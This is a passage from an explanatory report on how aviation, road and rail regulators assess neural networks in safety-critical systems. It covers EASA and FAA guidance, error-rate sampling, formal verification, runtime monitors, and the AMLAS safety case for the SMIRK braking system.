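The Collins example is of limited help to the maker of the runway detector. The Collins network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers could presumably compare the two on as many flights as they liked. No conventional algorithm supplies the correct runway corners for the detector's pictures, so people have to label the pictures or calculate the corners from survey data and the aircraft's position. The detector also needs a higher assurance level than the Collins network and has a far larger range of possible inputs.

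There appears to be little later US guidance. The news site Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA expected to issue a policy statement towards the end of 2024. The statement would tell applicants to disclose their use of AI and to discuss a route to certification early in development. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024, still recommends developing new standards and certification processes for AI.

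### What an applicant must follow

The runway detector's maker therefore has to deal with documents of very different authority.

| Document | Date | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing EU and US airworthiness regulations | In force | Binding on every applicant |
| EASA special condition | Set for each project | Binding on that project |
| FAA issue paper | Agreed for each project | Records the agreed approach for that project |
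| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance |
| FAA roadmap | 2024 | Strategy, with no new requirements |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposed rules, with EASA's responses to comments pending in September |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft guidance, closed for comment |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Due 31 December 2026 | Draft industry standard |

In Europe, the company would probably start by discussing the detector with EASA and agreeing on project conditions based on Issue 02. It could use the draft of ED-324 to plan the work, though the final text may differ. In the United States, it would propose its own evidence through an issue paper and could point to the Collins example for the general form.

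### Objections and EASA's position

EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments on NPA 2025-07 by September 2026. Engineers and researchers have raised two practical objections to its approach.

EASA sets objectives for developers but, as Werner (2026) complains in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, doesn't specify the tools or processes for meeting them. Werner complained in an earlier paper that developers also have no set format or method for defining the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. Two companies could therefore describe the same runway detector's operating conditions quite differently, and an assessor would struggle to compare their data sets or notice what one of them had left out.

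EASA's Issue 02 describes its means of compliance as anticipated and incomplete, to be filled in from research, certification projects and industry standards. There is a case for waiting, because a method that EASA prescribed too early might turn out to provide poor evidence. But the delay to ED-324 leaves applicants without the most important of those sources. The FAA's project-by-project approach also leaves applicants unsure which methods are acceptable, and its roadmap describes this uncertainty as a barrier to bringing products to market.

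The other objection is that the two authorities take different approaches. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA as working from general standards down to applications and the FAA as working from applications up, and they call for the two to harmonise their frameworks or find a practical way for them to coexist. Otherwise, a manufacturer that sells aircraft on both sides of the Atlantic might have to assemble two sets of evidence for one network.

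In the conference paper, EASA favours common terms, questions and expectations about evidence, but it has not argued for a single set of rules. It presents its framework as a point of reference that other authorities need not copy. This approach would help the runway detector's maker if EASA and the FAA both accepted the same test pictures and the same account of how the maker chose them. The joint standard is the most likely route to such an agreement, since the FAA's roadmap also favours industry consensus standards, but the standard would help only up to DAL C.

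## What evidence can be given for a particular network

EASA and the FAA leave applicants to propose their own methods, so each applicant has to decide what evidence suits its network. Tests on sampled inputs estimate how often the network is wrong, while a formal proof covers every input in a stated region. The applicant can also limit the harm a wrong answer does, check that the aircraft runs the network the engineers trained, and examine how the network reaches its answers.

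### How many samples an error rate needs

Suppose the maker of the runway detector tests it on n independent pictures and finds a misplaced corner in 2% of them. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this figure is likely to be from the true error rate:

P(|measured rate − true rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

If the company will accept a probability δ of being wrong by more than ε, it needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

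For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. Estimating the rate to within 0.01 then takes about 18,400 pictures. Estimating it to within 0.0001 takes about 184 million, because a tolerance 100 times smaller needs 10,000 times as many pictures. The 3/n rule needs far fewer pictures, but it works only when the network makes no mistakes in the test.

The pictures also have to be independent. The detector's camera would take 18,400 pictures in only about 20 approaches from three nautical miles, and these would provide much less evidence than 18,400 independent pictures.

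An applicant who knows how much the errors vary can manage with fewer samples. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, describe a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off, which no sensor on board measures. It uses 14 readings, such as speed and engine power, taken twice a second over 25 time steps. The researchers wanted 99% confidence that the average error across the whole operating domain was within 5% of the average in their test. Assuming a normal distribution, this takes

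n > (2.576σ / (0.05 × average error))²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. The answer was 1,811 samples, and they had 2,110. With the same figures, Hoeffding's inequality would have asked for about 290,000, because it makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed.

They also used bootstrapping, which recalculates the average on thousands of random resamples of the test data and doesn't require a normal distribution. This put the average error below 2% of the maximum take-off weight, against a limit of 3.15%. But neither calculation can account for kinds of flight missing from the test data.

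An average error is also a poor guide to the worst case. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) reports a related weight estimator with an average error of 0.053 on a normalised scale and a largest error of 0.55. If a terrain warning depends on the estimated weight, the error on a given take-off matters more than the fleet average.

### From a safety target to a miss rate per image

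Regulators set safety targets per flight or per flight hour, while engineers measure a network's errors per picture. Linking the two is new to aviation, because conventional software has a development assurance level but no failure rate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works out the link for a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft is approaching a "No Entry" sign. A failure would be minor because the pilots also watch for signs. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign on at most 2 in 10,000 taxi runs.

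The system looks at 12 images in turn and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each miss has probability p and is independent of the others, the probability of failure is

C(12, 7)p⁷(1 − p)⁵ + C(12, 8)p⁸(1 − p)⁴ + … + p¹²,

where C(12, 7) is the number of ways to choose seven images from 12. A miss rate of 0.124 gives almost exactly the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. To check it, he takes half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124 as the tolerance in Hoeffding's inequality, with 99.9% confidence, and arrives at 26,393 independent samples.

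A network can meet this requirement while the system fails to meet the safety target. Suppose the sun's glare hides the sign in all 12 images on one taxi run in 1,000, and the network never misses a sign otherwise. Its miss rate per image is 0.1%, a hundredth of what the requirement allows, but the system fails five times as often as the target allows.

Pai accepts that successive images are not independent, but says that the formula only sets the requirement and that engineers must verify the component on realistic sequences. This is fair, but it leaves most of the testing to do. By the 3/n rule, showing that the system meets its target takes 15,000 taxi runs without a missed sign. The requirements also ignore false alarms, which Pai says makes them too optimistic.

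The formula would be even more misleading at higher levels of safety. For a miss rate of 2%, it gives a probability of failure below one in a billion. An engineer could measure a 2% miss rate in an ordinary test, but the one-in-a-billion figure follows only if the images are independent.

### Proving a bound for every input

Formal verification calculates limits on a network's output for all inputs in a region, so it doesn't depend on sampling. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two neurons, and the output

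y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x).

ReLU turns negative values into zero, and the requirement is that y never exceeds 0.6.

The simplest method follows the range of possible values through the network. Both x − 0.5 and 0.5 − x lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 0.5, and y is at most 1. This bound neither proves nor disproves the requirement. The method doesn't account for the fact that the two neurons can't both be active at once.

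Splitting the range at 0.5 solves the problem. If x is between 0 and 0.5, the first neuron gives 0 and the second at most 0.5. If x is between 0.5 and 1, the second gives 0 and the first at most 0.5. In both halves y is at most 0.5. This proves the requirement for every x, which testing could not do because there are infinitely many values.

Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Modern verifiers avoid many of the splits by limiting each neuron's output with sloping lines instead of fixed numbers. Over the range in the example, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 0.5)/2. The first neuron is therefore at most x/2 and the second at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these limits, x cancels, so y is at most 0.5 without any splitting. In larger networks the lines are usually too loose to settle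 the question alone, and the verifier has to split as well.

Valot and colleagues used range calculations of this kind on the helicopter network. They first replaced some of its functions with versions whose outputs always stay between 0 and 1. This let them prove that no permitted input would make an intermediate result too large for the computer's number format, though the proof does not show that the network's weights are correct.

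### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The best-known use of formal verification on a neural network concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each encounter in advance and stored it in tables. The raw tables take up hundreds of gigabytes, but current flight computers have only a few hundred megabytes of memory, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in much less space.

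In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that puts off each split until it is necessary. They used it to check ten properties of an early version of ACAS Xu made up of 45 networks. Each network had five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, or about 13,000 weights. One of these properties was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when a nearby aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the network's own aircraft.

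Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, say this shows that verification is feasible for small networks, but that the computation Reluplex needs grows exponentially with network size. They also cite a later comparison of verifiers on collision avoidance, which found none that could both settle every question and handle large networks.

The ten properties also cover only part of what the tables contain, so a network could satisfy all of them and still give bad advice in an encounter that none of them covers.

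### What current verifiers can do

Verifiers now compete every year on shared problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools in its July 2026 results, with α,β-CROWN first. That tool combines sloping bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors.

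The networks have grown much larger since Reluplex. One of the tools, ACT, entered benchmarks that ranged from the ACAS Xu networks to a vision transformer and VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, some 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But a tool can enter a benchmark without solving it, and the best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points even if it solved only a few of the problems, so the ranking doesn't show how much the tools can prove.

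The questions also tend to be narrower for image classifiers. In a typical problem, the tool receives one picture of a handwritten digit and a limit on how much each pixel may change. It must prove that no permitted change alters the predicted class, or find one that does. Such a proof for the runway detector would cover only small pixel changes to one picture, and not the same runway in rain, because nobody has a formula for all the ways rain can change a picture.

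A verifier can contain mistakes. In a competition between verifiers, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers often don't know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof that a network meets a requirement and another reports that it doesn't, the second has to produce an input that breaks the requirement. A false proof could therefore go unnoticed if no other tool found such an input.

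Many verifiers' proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers when they run a network. In 2026 the organisers tightened their rules so that a counterexample counts against another tool's proof only if it breaks the requirement, with no tolerance, when a standard program runs the network. Ladner and colleagues warn that borderline cases may still come out differently on another computer. An applicant who relies on a proof therefore also has to show that the network's outputs on the aircraft's computer stay close enough to those of the network in the proof.

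### Monitors and fallbacks

If designers can't prove that a network is correct, they can still limit the harm its errors cause. A runtime monitor checks the network while it runs and rejects any answer that fails the check. The system then switches to a fallback, ideally a simpler program that engineers have verified by conventional methods.

EASA's guidance covers monitoring the network's input, output and internal representation of the situation. The helicopter system checks the input with fixed rules and marks the estimated weight as invalid if the flight readings fall outside the range the network was designed for. A second detector looks for unusual readings, but it is itself a learned model of a kind the first issue of ED-324 will not cover. For a landing system, an output check can test whether the four corners form a shape that a real runway could have when seen from the air.

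A fallback has to be good enough to use. For the helicopter, the obvious candidate is the method operators use now, which adds up the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload to give a deliberately pessimistic total. The runway detector has no equivalent program, so its system might have to remove the guidance and let the pilot decide whether to continue or abandon the approach. That is acceptable in clear weather, but much less so for an automatic landing in fog.

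A monitor's effect on the failure rate is easier to calculate than to demonstrate by testing. If a network errs once in 1,000 trials and a monitor catches 99% of its errors, one undetected error remains per 100,000 trials. To support the 99% figure by the 3/n rule, testers would need 300 real errors, all of them caught. Collecting 300 errors from this network takes about 300,000 trials, as many as testing the whole system directly. Engineers can save time by creating errors artificially, but those may be easier to catch than real ones.

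### Safety nets

A safety net is a monitor and fallback for a network whose correct answers are all known in advance. Engineers compare the network with the full table of correct answers and copy every entry the network gets wrong into a smaller table. In operation, the system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if the table has no entry for the input. The combined system therefore agrees with the full table at every point.

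Christensen and colleagues published the first open-source version in August 2026, for two simplified collision-avoidance systems based on early prototypes of ACAS X. They trained 40 small networks for the horizontal system and nine for the vertical one. They used all the data for both training and testing, since the networks never receive an entry outside the table.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
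|---|---|---|
| Points in the full table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues argue that the generalisation bound EASA asks for is zero here. Even a poor network would qualify, because the stored corrections would make up for its mistakes.

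The guarantee applies only to the points in the table, and it depends on the table itself being right. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest point, whereas the original system interpolates between points. The horizontal table has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, about nine degrees apart on average. Earlier work by Damour, De Grancey and colleagues in 2021 proved a stronger result, agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

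At the scale tested, the networks save no memory over a plain list with one byte of advice for each point. The simplified horizontal system takes up 4.76 MiB and the vertical one 223 MiB, while such lists would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB. The reported saving comes from a comparison with a table-based ACAS X, which takes at least 4 GiB but is a much larger system. The researchers expect that storing the corrections more efficiently would cut the vertical system to about 20 MiB.

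The case for using networks therefore depends on the full system. A comparable table for ACAS Xu would have around 1.2 billion points in each part. Christensen and colleagues say the sizes they report are not an estimate for a certified version.

The method can't work for a camera, because there are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of even ten by ten pixels, and nobody could list the right answer for each.

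### Whether the aircraft runs the trained network

Converting a trained network to run on the aircraft's processor can change its results even when the weights stay the same. Computers round after each step, so the order of additions can affect the result, and different software may use a different order. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100 because each sum is rounded down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A network performs thousands or millions of additions.

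Valot and colleagues (2025) distinguish four levels at which two versions of a network can match. At the first level, the versions share only their mathematics. The second level adds the same number format, and the third adds the same order of operations. At the fourth, the processor also carries out each operation in the same way, so the outputs are identical to the last bit.

Exact agreement can take a lot of work to achieve, so the paper offers a weaker test called semantics preservation, in which the deployed network has to meet every requirement the trained network met. Suppose the trained network's largest error is 0.55 and the limit is 1.0. If the deployed network's output never differs from the trained network's by more than 0.44, its largest error is at most 0.99, which is within the limit. The engineers repeat this calculation for each requirement and use the smallest margin.

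The smallest margin for the weight estimator in that paper was 0.008, on a requirement for how much of the variation in weight the network explains.

| Number format | Largest difference from the trained network | Within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on a flight processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
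| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| bfloat16, a shortened 32-bit format | 0.02 | No |

The other formats ran on an ordinary server. The differences were all measured on 4,288 test inputs, so the results don't prove that the margin holds for every input. The paper notes that EASA's guidance limits this check to the test data, which may not be enough.

In 2026, Valot and colleagues required exact agreement for the newer helicopter network. On the test data, eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format matched the trained network to the last bit. The ninth did not match at first because it used an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step, rounding once instead of twice. It matched when the engineers told the compiler not to use that instruction.

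They supported the test with evidence about how they produced the code. They drew the network's calculations in a modelling tool whose code generator aviation authorities can accept as qualified, and reviewed the drawing against the exported network. They kept the weights in a separate file so that engineers could retrain the network without changing the code. The aircraft verifies the file's checksum before using the network. This evidence helps to show that the aircraft runs the network the engineers trained, but any errors the network learned in training would remain.

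### Looking inside a landing system

Tests can't always show whether a network finds a runway by its markings or by an incidental feature of the training images. Valentin and colleagues looked for evidence of this inside a network that locates the four corners of a runway. They argue that before a network is approved, it should at least distinguish content, such as runway edges, from style, such as colour or haze, and rely mainly on content.

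Their network is a vision transformer, which divides each picture into 256 patches and describes each patch by 384 numbers. The researchers approximated each description as a combination of at most eight patterns from a dictionary of 512, much as a sparse autoencoder does. All the pictures show runways, but they came from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite images, and each source's pictures look different. A pattern that appears about equally often in all four sources probably has to do with runways, while one that appears mostly in a single source probably reflects that source's style.

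They measured this by dividing the standard deviation of a pattern's four frequencies by their average. Frequencies of 10%, 11%, 9% and 10% give 0.07, while 30%, 2%, 1% and 1% give 1.46. They called the half of the patterns with the lowest values "content" and the other half "style". They then estimated how much each pattern affected the predicted corners from its average strength and its weight in the last layer. Content patterns accounted for about 82% of the total.

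This figure is hard to interpret because splitting the patterns at the midpoint labels half of them as content in any network. Rare patterns tend to vary more between sources and contribute less to the total, so content would probably score above 50% in many networks. A second network, which had no earlier training on other pictures, scored 80%, although its average error was 7.4 pixels compared with 4.4 for the first. The score therefore didn't distinguish the better network from the worse one. According to Valentin and colleagues, errors of more than two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

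The study also produced a runtime monitor for the network's internal representation of the situation, the monitoring target researchers have studied least. The monitor checks which patterns are active and accepts the prediction only if enough of the useful ones are. Using about 34 of the 512 patterns, it distinguished images containing a runway from images with all four corners out of view, with a ROC-AUC of 0.96. This was a fairly easy test, because an image without the corners has no right answer. An image in which fog hides one edge of the runway would be a harder and more useful test.

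The researchers acknowledge that if all four sources shared a feature such as clear skies, their method would wrongly treat it as content. None of the four is a camera on a real aircraft, so this could easily happen. For each pattern, the method provides the pictures that activate it most strongly, which an assessor can inspect. But no standard yet specifies which patterns a landing system should have.

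### The levels reached so far

Most published work addresses the lower assurance levels. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown networks to be compatible with conventional assurance up to DAL C for selected uses, such as classifying runway signs. This finding concerns methods, and none of the four cases below is an approved product.

| Case | Level or severity | Main evidence | What remains open |
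|---|---|---|---|
| "No Entry" sign detector (Pai) | Minor failure | A required miss rate derived from the safety target | Whether a real network meets the target on whole taxi runs |
| Helicopter weight estimator (Valot and colleagues, 2026) | DAL C, assumed | Tests of average error, exact copies on the test data, proof against overflow | Large errors on individual flights |
| Simplified collision avoidance (Christensen and colleagues) | None assigned, though a wrong advisory could be catastrophic | Agreement with the table at every point | Behaviour between points and in the full system |
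| Runway corner detector (Valentin and colleagues) | None assigned | Reliance on content, and a monitor | Almost everything else an approval needs |

Formal proof could in principle support a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, which sampling can't demonstrate, but it needs a precise statement of what the network must do. Collision-avoidance networks have such a statement because their designers calculated the correct advice in advance. A camera system has only labelled examples, so a proof can cover inputs close to those examples but not every runway.

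Aviation usually uses redundancy to reach a very low failure rate with less reliable parts. Pai notes that his single-channel design is the weakest arrangement, and that redundant or dissimilar channels would relax the target for each part. If two runway detectors failed independently, each once in 100,000 hours, they would fail together once in ten billion hours. But two networks trained on similar pictures will probably be error-prone on the same scenes. Measuring how often they fail together would take as long as testing a single detector against the same target.

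## How road vehicles and railways are assessed

Cars that use neural networks to recognise people and other vehicles are already on public roads, while aviation authorities are still deciding how to approve such components. Road regulators haven't found a way to prove that a neural network is safe. They rely more on a driver who can take over, the manufacturer's argument that the vehicle is safe, and reports of what happens once it is in use. Railways have failure targets much like aviation's, which are similarly difficult to apply to a neural network.

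### The four road standards

Carmakers use different standards for failures caused by faulty parts and failures that happen with every part in working order. Suppose a car brakes automatically when a network recognises a pedestrian in its path. It might fail to brake because a faulty memory chip corrupts one of the network's weights, or because the network doesn't recognise someone in unusual clothes.

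Under ISO 26262, which covers faults, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the driving situation arises, and how easily the driver could control it. The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. A potentially fatal hazard in a common situation gets ASIL B if drivers can easily control it and ASIL D if they usually can't. The level sets how rigorous development must be. At ASIL D, dangerous random hardware failures should occur less than about once in 100 million hours. The standard suits the processor and the code that runs the neural network, but the network's weights don't follow from written requirements in the way it specifies.

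ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns systems that perform badly without any fault. Engineers look for conditions that could make the system behave dangerously, such as low sun or a partly hidden pedestrian. They test known dangerous scenarios, then search for unknown ones. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the design or restrict its use. For a learned component, this means finding where it performs poorly and showing that those cases are rare or harmless enough. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks, so it does not cover backdoor triggers.

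ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to AI. It covers a learned component's safety requirements, data, training, testing and monitoring in service, and it calls for an argument that ties the evidence together. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, covers a whole autonomous product. The manufacturer writes a safety case and an independent assessor reviews it. For a learned component, the manufacturer has to justify its choice of training data and explain how it handles situations missing from that data. The standard lists many topics to consider but sets no minimum performance for road use.

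None of the four is law in itself, but a carmaker may have to follow one because a customer's contract requires it, or because an approval authority or court treats it as normal good practice.

### Approval before sale and self-certification

In Europe, a manufacturer needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a new type of car. In November 2026, Germany's authority approved a Mercedes-Benz system that can steer, brake and change lanes through city traffic (*Mercedes-Benz becomes first carmaker to get regulatory approval*, 2026). It granted the approval under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. The driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over.

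For driverless vehicles, the European Commission's approval rules require manufacturers to supplement performance tests with documents demonstrating that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. National permits for testing and deploying automated vehicles don't automatically apply in other EU countries. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* reports that European Parliament committees backed mutual recognition of these permits in November 2026, and that the full Parliament is expected to vote in December.

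In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a vehicle meets federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves it before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test vehicles afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. Individual states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. Many federal standards assume a human driver, and NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a project that examined how 81 of them apply to new designs, including automated vehicles.

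In the United States, a company can introduce a learned component without first getting a federal assessor's approval, so people outside the company might examine the evidence only after something goes wrong.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. The forum added identical rules to two international agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not require members to accept each other's approvals. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that rules under this agreement take effect through each country's own rulemaking.

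The version for the 1958 agreement is UN Regulation 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, it covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the new rules would take effect in "roughly one month", but an official of the responsible working party told the news agency AFP that he expected January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation 185, because members of the 1958 agreement normally have six months to object to a new regulation.

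The rules require the manufacturer to run an audited safety management system, show that its simulations and other tests are credible, record safety data in the vehicle, and report on performance after sale. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, which, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), must show that the automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under Regulation 185, the approval authority reviews the case.

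This benchmark is hard to test. US traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n rule a manufacturer would need nearly 300 million miles without a death to show that its system is no worse than average. A competent and careful driver is presumably better than average, so matching one would take even more miles to show. The Korea Herald cites an estimate of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, together they would cover 300 million miles in nine months. But they run several companies' software, which changes with each update, and a company needs approval before it has a large fleet. Approval therefore depends heavily on simulation and shorter road trials, and monitoring after approval has to provide the rest of the evidence.

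Authorities may also interpret the benchmark differently. Guidance on suitable evidence was still in draft before the working party's September meeting, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows. Some countries will add their own requirements. China is preparing mandatory national standards with more technical detail, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

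### Building a safety case with AMLAS

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. A safety case breaks a broad claim, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians", into narrower claims that tests or other evidence can support. Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases assume a fixed specification and well-understood components. A learned component meets neither assumption, so its developers need another way to choose the narrower claims.

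AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, has six stages, which together produce 34 documents, data sets and other items. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies the whole method to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and a runtime monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data. If both checks succeed and the result is physically plausible, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

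1. Scoping: the engineers decide which safety requirements the learned component must meet. SMIRK must brake if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian. It can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something else, known as ghost braking. A driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but can do nothing about ghost braking.
2. Requirements: they turn these needs into measurable limits within an operational design domain. SMIRK's domain is a rural single-lane road on a clear day, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.
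3. Data: they specify data that is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and divide it into sets for development, internal testing and final verification. The simulator produced 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures and 100 with five simple shapes, such as cones. No figure or shape appeared in more than one set.
4. Learning: they train the model and check it on the internal test data. SMIRK uses YOLOv5s, a standard object detector with about 7.5 million weights.
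5. Verification: people who didn't build the model test it on data that played no part in its development. For SMIRK, engineers from another company did this with 208,884 images.
6. Deployment: the engineers put the model into the full system, test it in realistic scenarios and record its known errors.

Each stage ends with an argument, and the six arguments together form the safety case for the learned component. An assessor can then trace a claim about braking back to the requirement, images and test result behind it.

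### What the SMIRK tests found

The table gives the main results on the verification images, with and without the monitor.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of all images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, as a share of all images | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
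| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row has two limits because the paper's written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, while its results table sets the limit at 3%. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement, but neither version of the component meets them all as written. SMIRK exceeds the 1% limit when it runs with the monitor. Without the monitor it meets that limit but exceeds the one on false positives.

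The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. If the reconstruction is poor, the image probably differs from the training data, and SMIRK rejects it. The monitor cut false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972.

Most of the extra misses involved one figure, a male construction worker. The network alone missed him in 54 images. With the monitor added, SMIRK missed him in 2,600, about 4% of the images that showed him. The training figures wore casual or business clothes, so the monitor probably treated the worker's clothes as unfamiliar. All the extra misses were within 50 metres, a distance a car at 70 km/h covers in under three seconds. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so a single mistaken rejection could prevent it from braking for that person.

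The false positives are less worrying than they look, because a detection counts as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the total area they cover. A box around only the top 40% of a child therefore counts as a false positive, although braking would be the right response. With the monitor on, distant children accounted for most of the remaining false positives, and SMIRK rejected every simple shape.

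In the full simulation, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. One collision happened at almost full speed, after a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car. Both collisions counted as passes, because a pass required only that SMIRK brake. The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, too few to reveal a fault that might affect a few approaches in a hundred.

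SMIRK also never braked for a shape in 13 scenarios or in 13 variants with slightly altered settings. Even if these 26 tests had been a random sample of real driving, they would be consistent with ghost braking in up to 11% of such encounters. They were far from random, because the simulator contains only what programmers add to it, and a few plain shapes represented every animal, bin and road sign that a real car might meet.

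The images are also less varied than their large number suggests. The pedestrian images used for verification came from 1,848 scenarios with only three figures, all with the same radar signature. Borg and colleagues had found in earlier work that similar tests can give considerably different results in another simulator. SMIRK also missed 22% of pedestrians who were partly outside the camera's view, a weakness that does not show in the overall averages.

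Borg and colleagues argue that their evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's narrow domain, but they warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. Because they published the data and the whole argument, other people can find problems such as the missed construction worker. A manufacturer's safety case is usually confidential, so only its own staff and the assessor could find problems in it.

### Railways

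Railway engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. A SIL 4 function, such as preventing a train from passing a red signal, must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours, and a SIL 1 function less than once in 100,000 hours. In the EU, the European Union Agency for Railways or a national authority authorises the train, and an independent body checks how the company assessed the risks.

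EN 50716, published in 2023, is the European standard for railway software. It replaced separate standards for signalling and for trains. Developers must trace each requirement through the design and code to a test, and use stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels. As with DO-178C in aviation, this process suits the code that runs a neural network, such as one that detects people on the track, but not the network's weights.

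It is also unclear how well the network would have to detect obstacles. On most main lines, a human driver watches for them, and railways have never had to assign a SIL to the driver's eyesight. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs almost a kilometre to stop. At that distance, a person half a metre wide would span less than two pixels in an image 4,000 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree field of view. A human driver often couldn't stop in time either, so regulators have to decide whether a driverless train should match the driver or do better. Driverless metros mostly avoid the question by running on closed tracks, often with platform doors.

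Recent projects have turned to safety cases. The German research project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens, worked on one for a driverless regional train that uses learned components to detect obstacles. Its researchers proposed listing the known weaknesses of learned components, such as overconfidence on unfamiliar images, and providing evidence that the developers have dealt with each one. That evidence can come from data checks, simulation, track trials and monitoring in operation. This approach resembles AMLAS, but it still needs a failure rate. If obstacle detection needed SIL 4, the 3/n rule would require 300 million hours without a dangerous failure.

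### The three sectors compared

A car can usually pull over when its software has low confidence in an output, and drivers still supervise many of the learned functions in cars. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and a train can't steer around an obstacle. These differences help explain why learned functions were used in road vehicles first, although the road sector has the least precise target for how well they must work.

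| | Aviation | Road | Railways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | EASA or the FAA | A national authority in Europe; the manufacturer certifies itself in the United States | The EU railway agency or a national authority, after an independent assessment |
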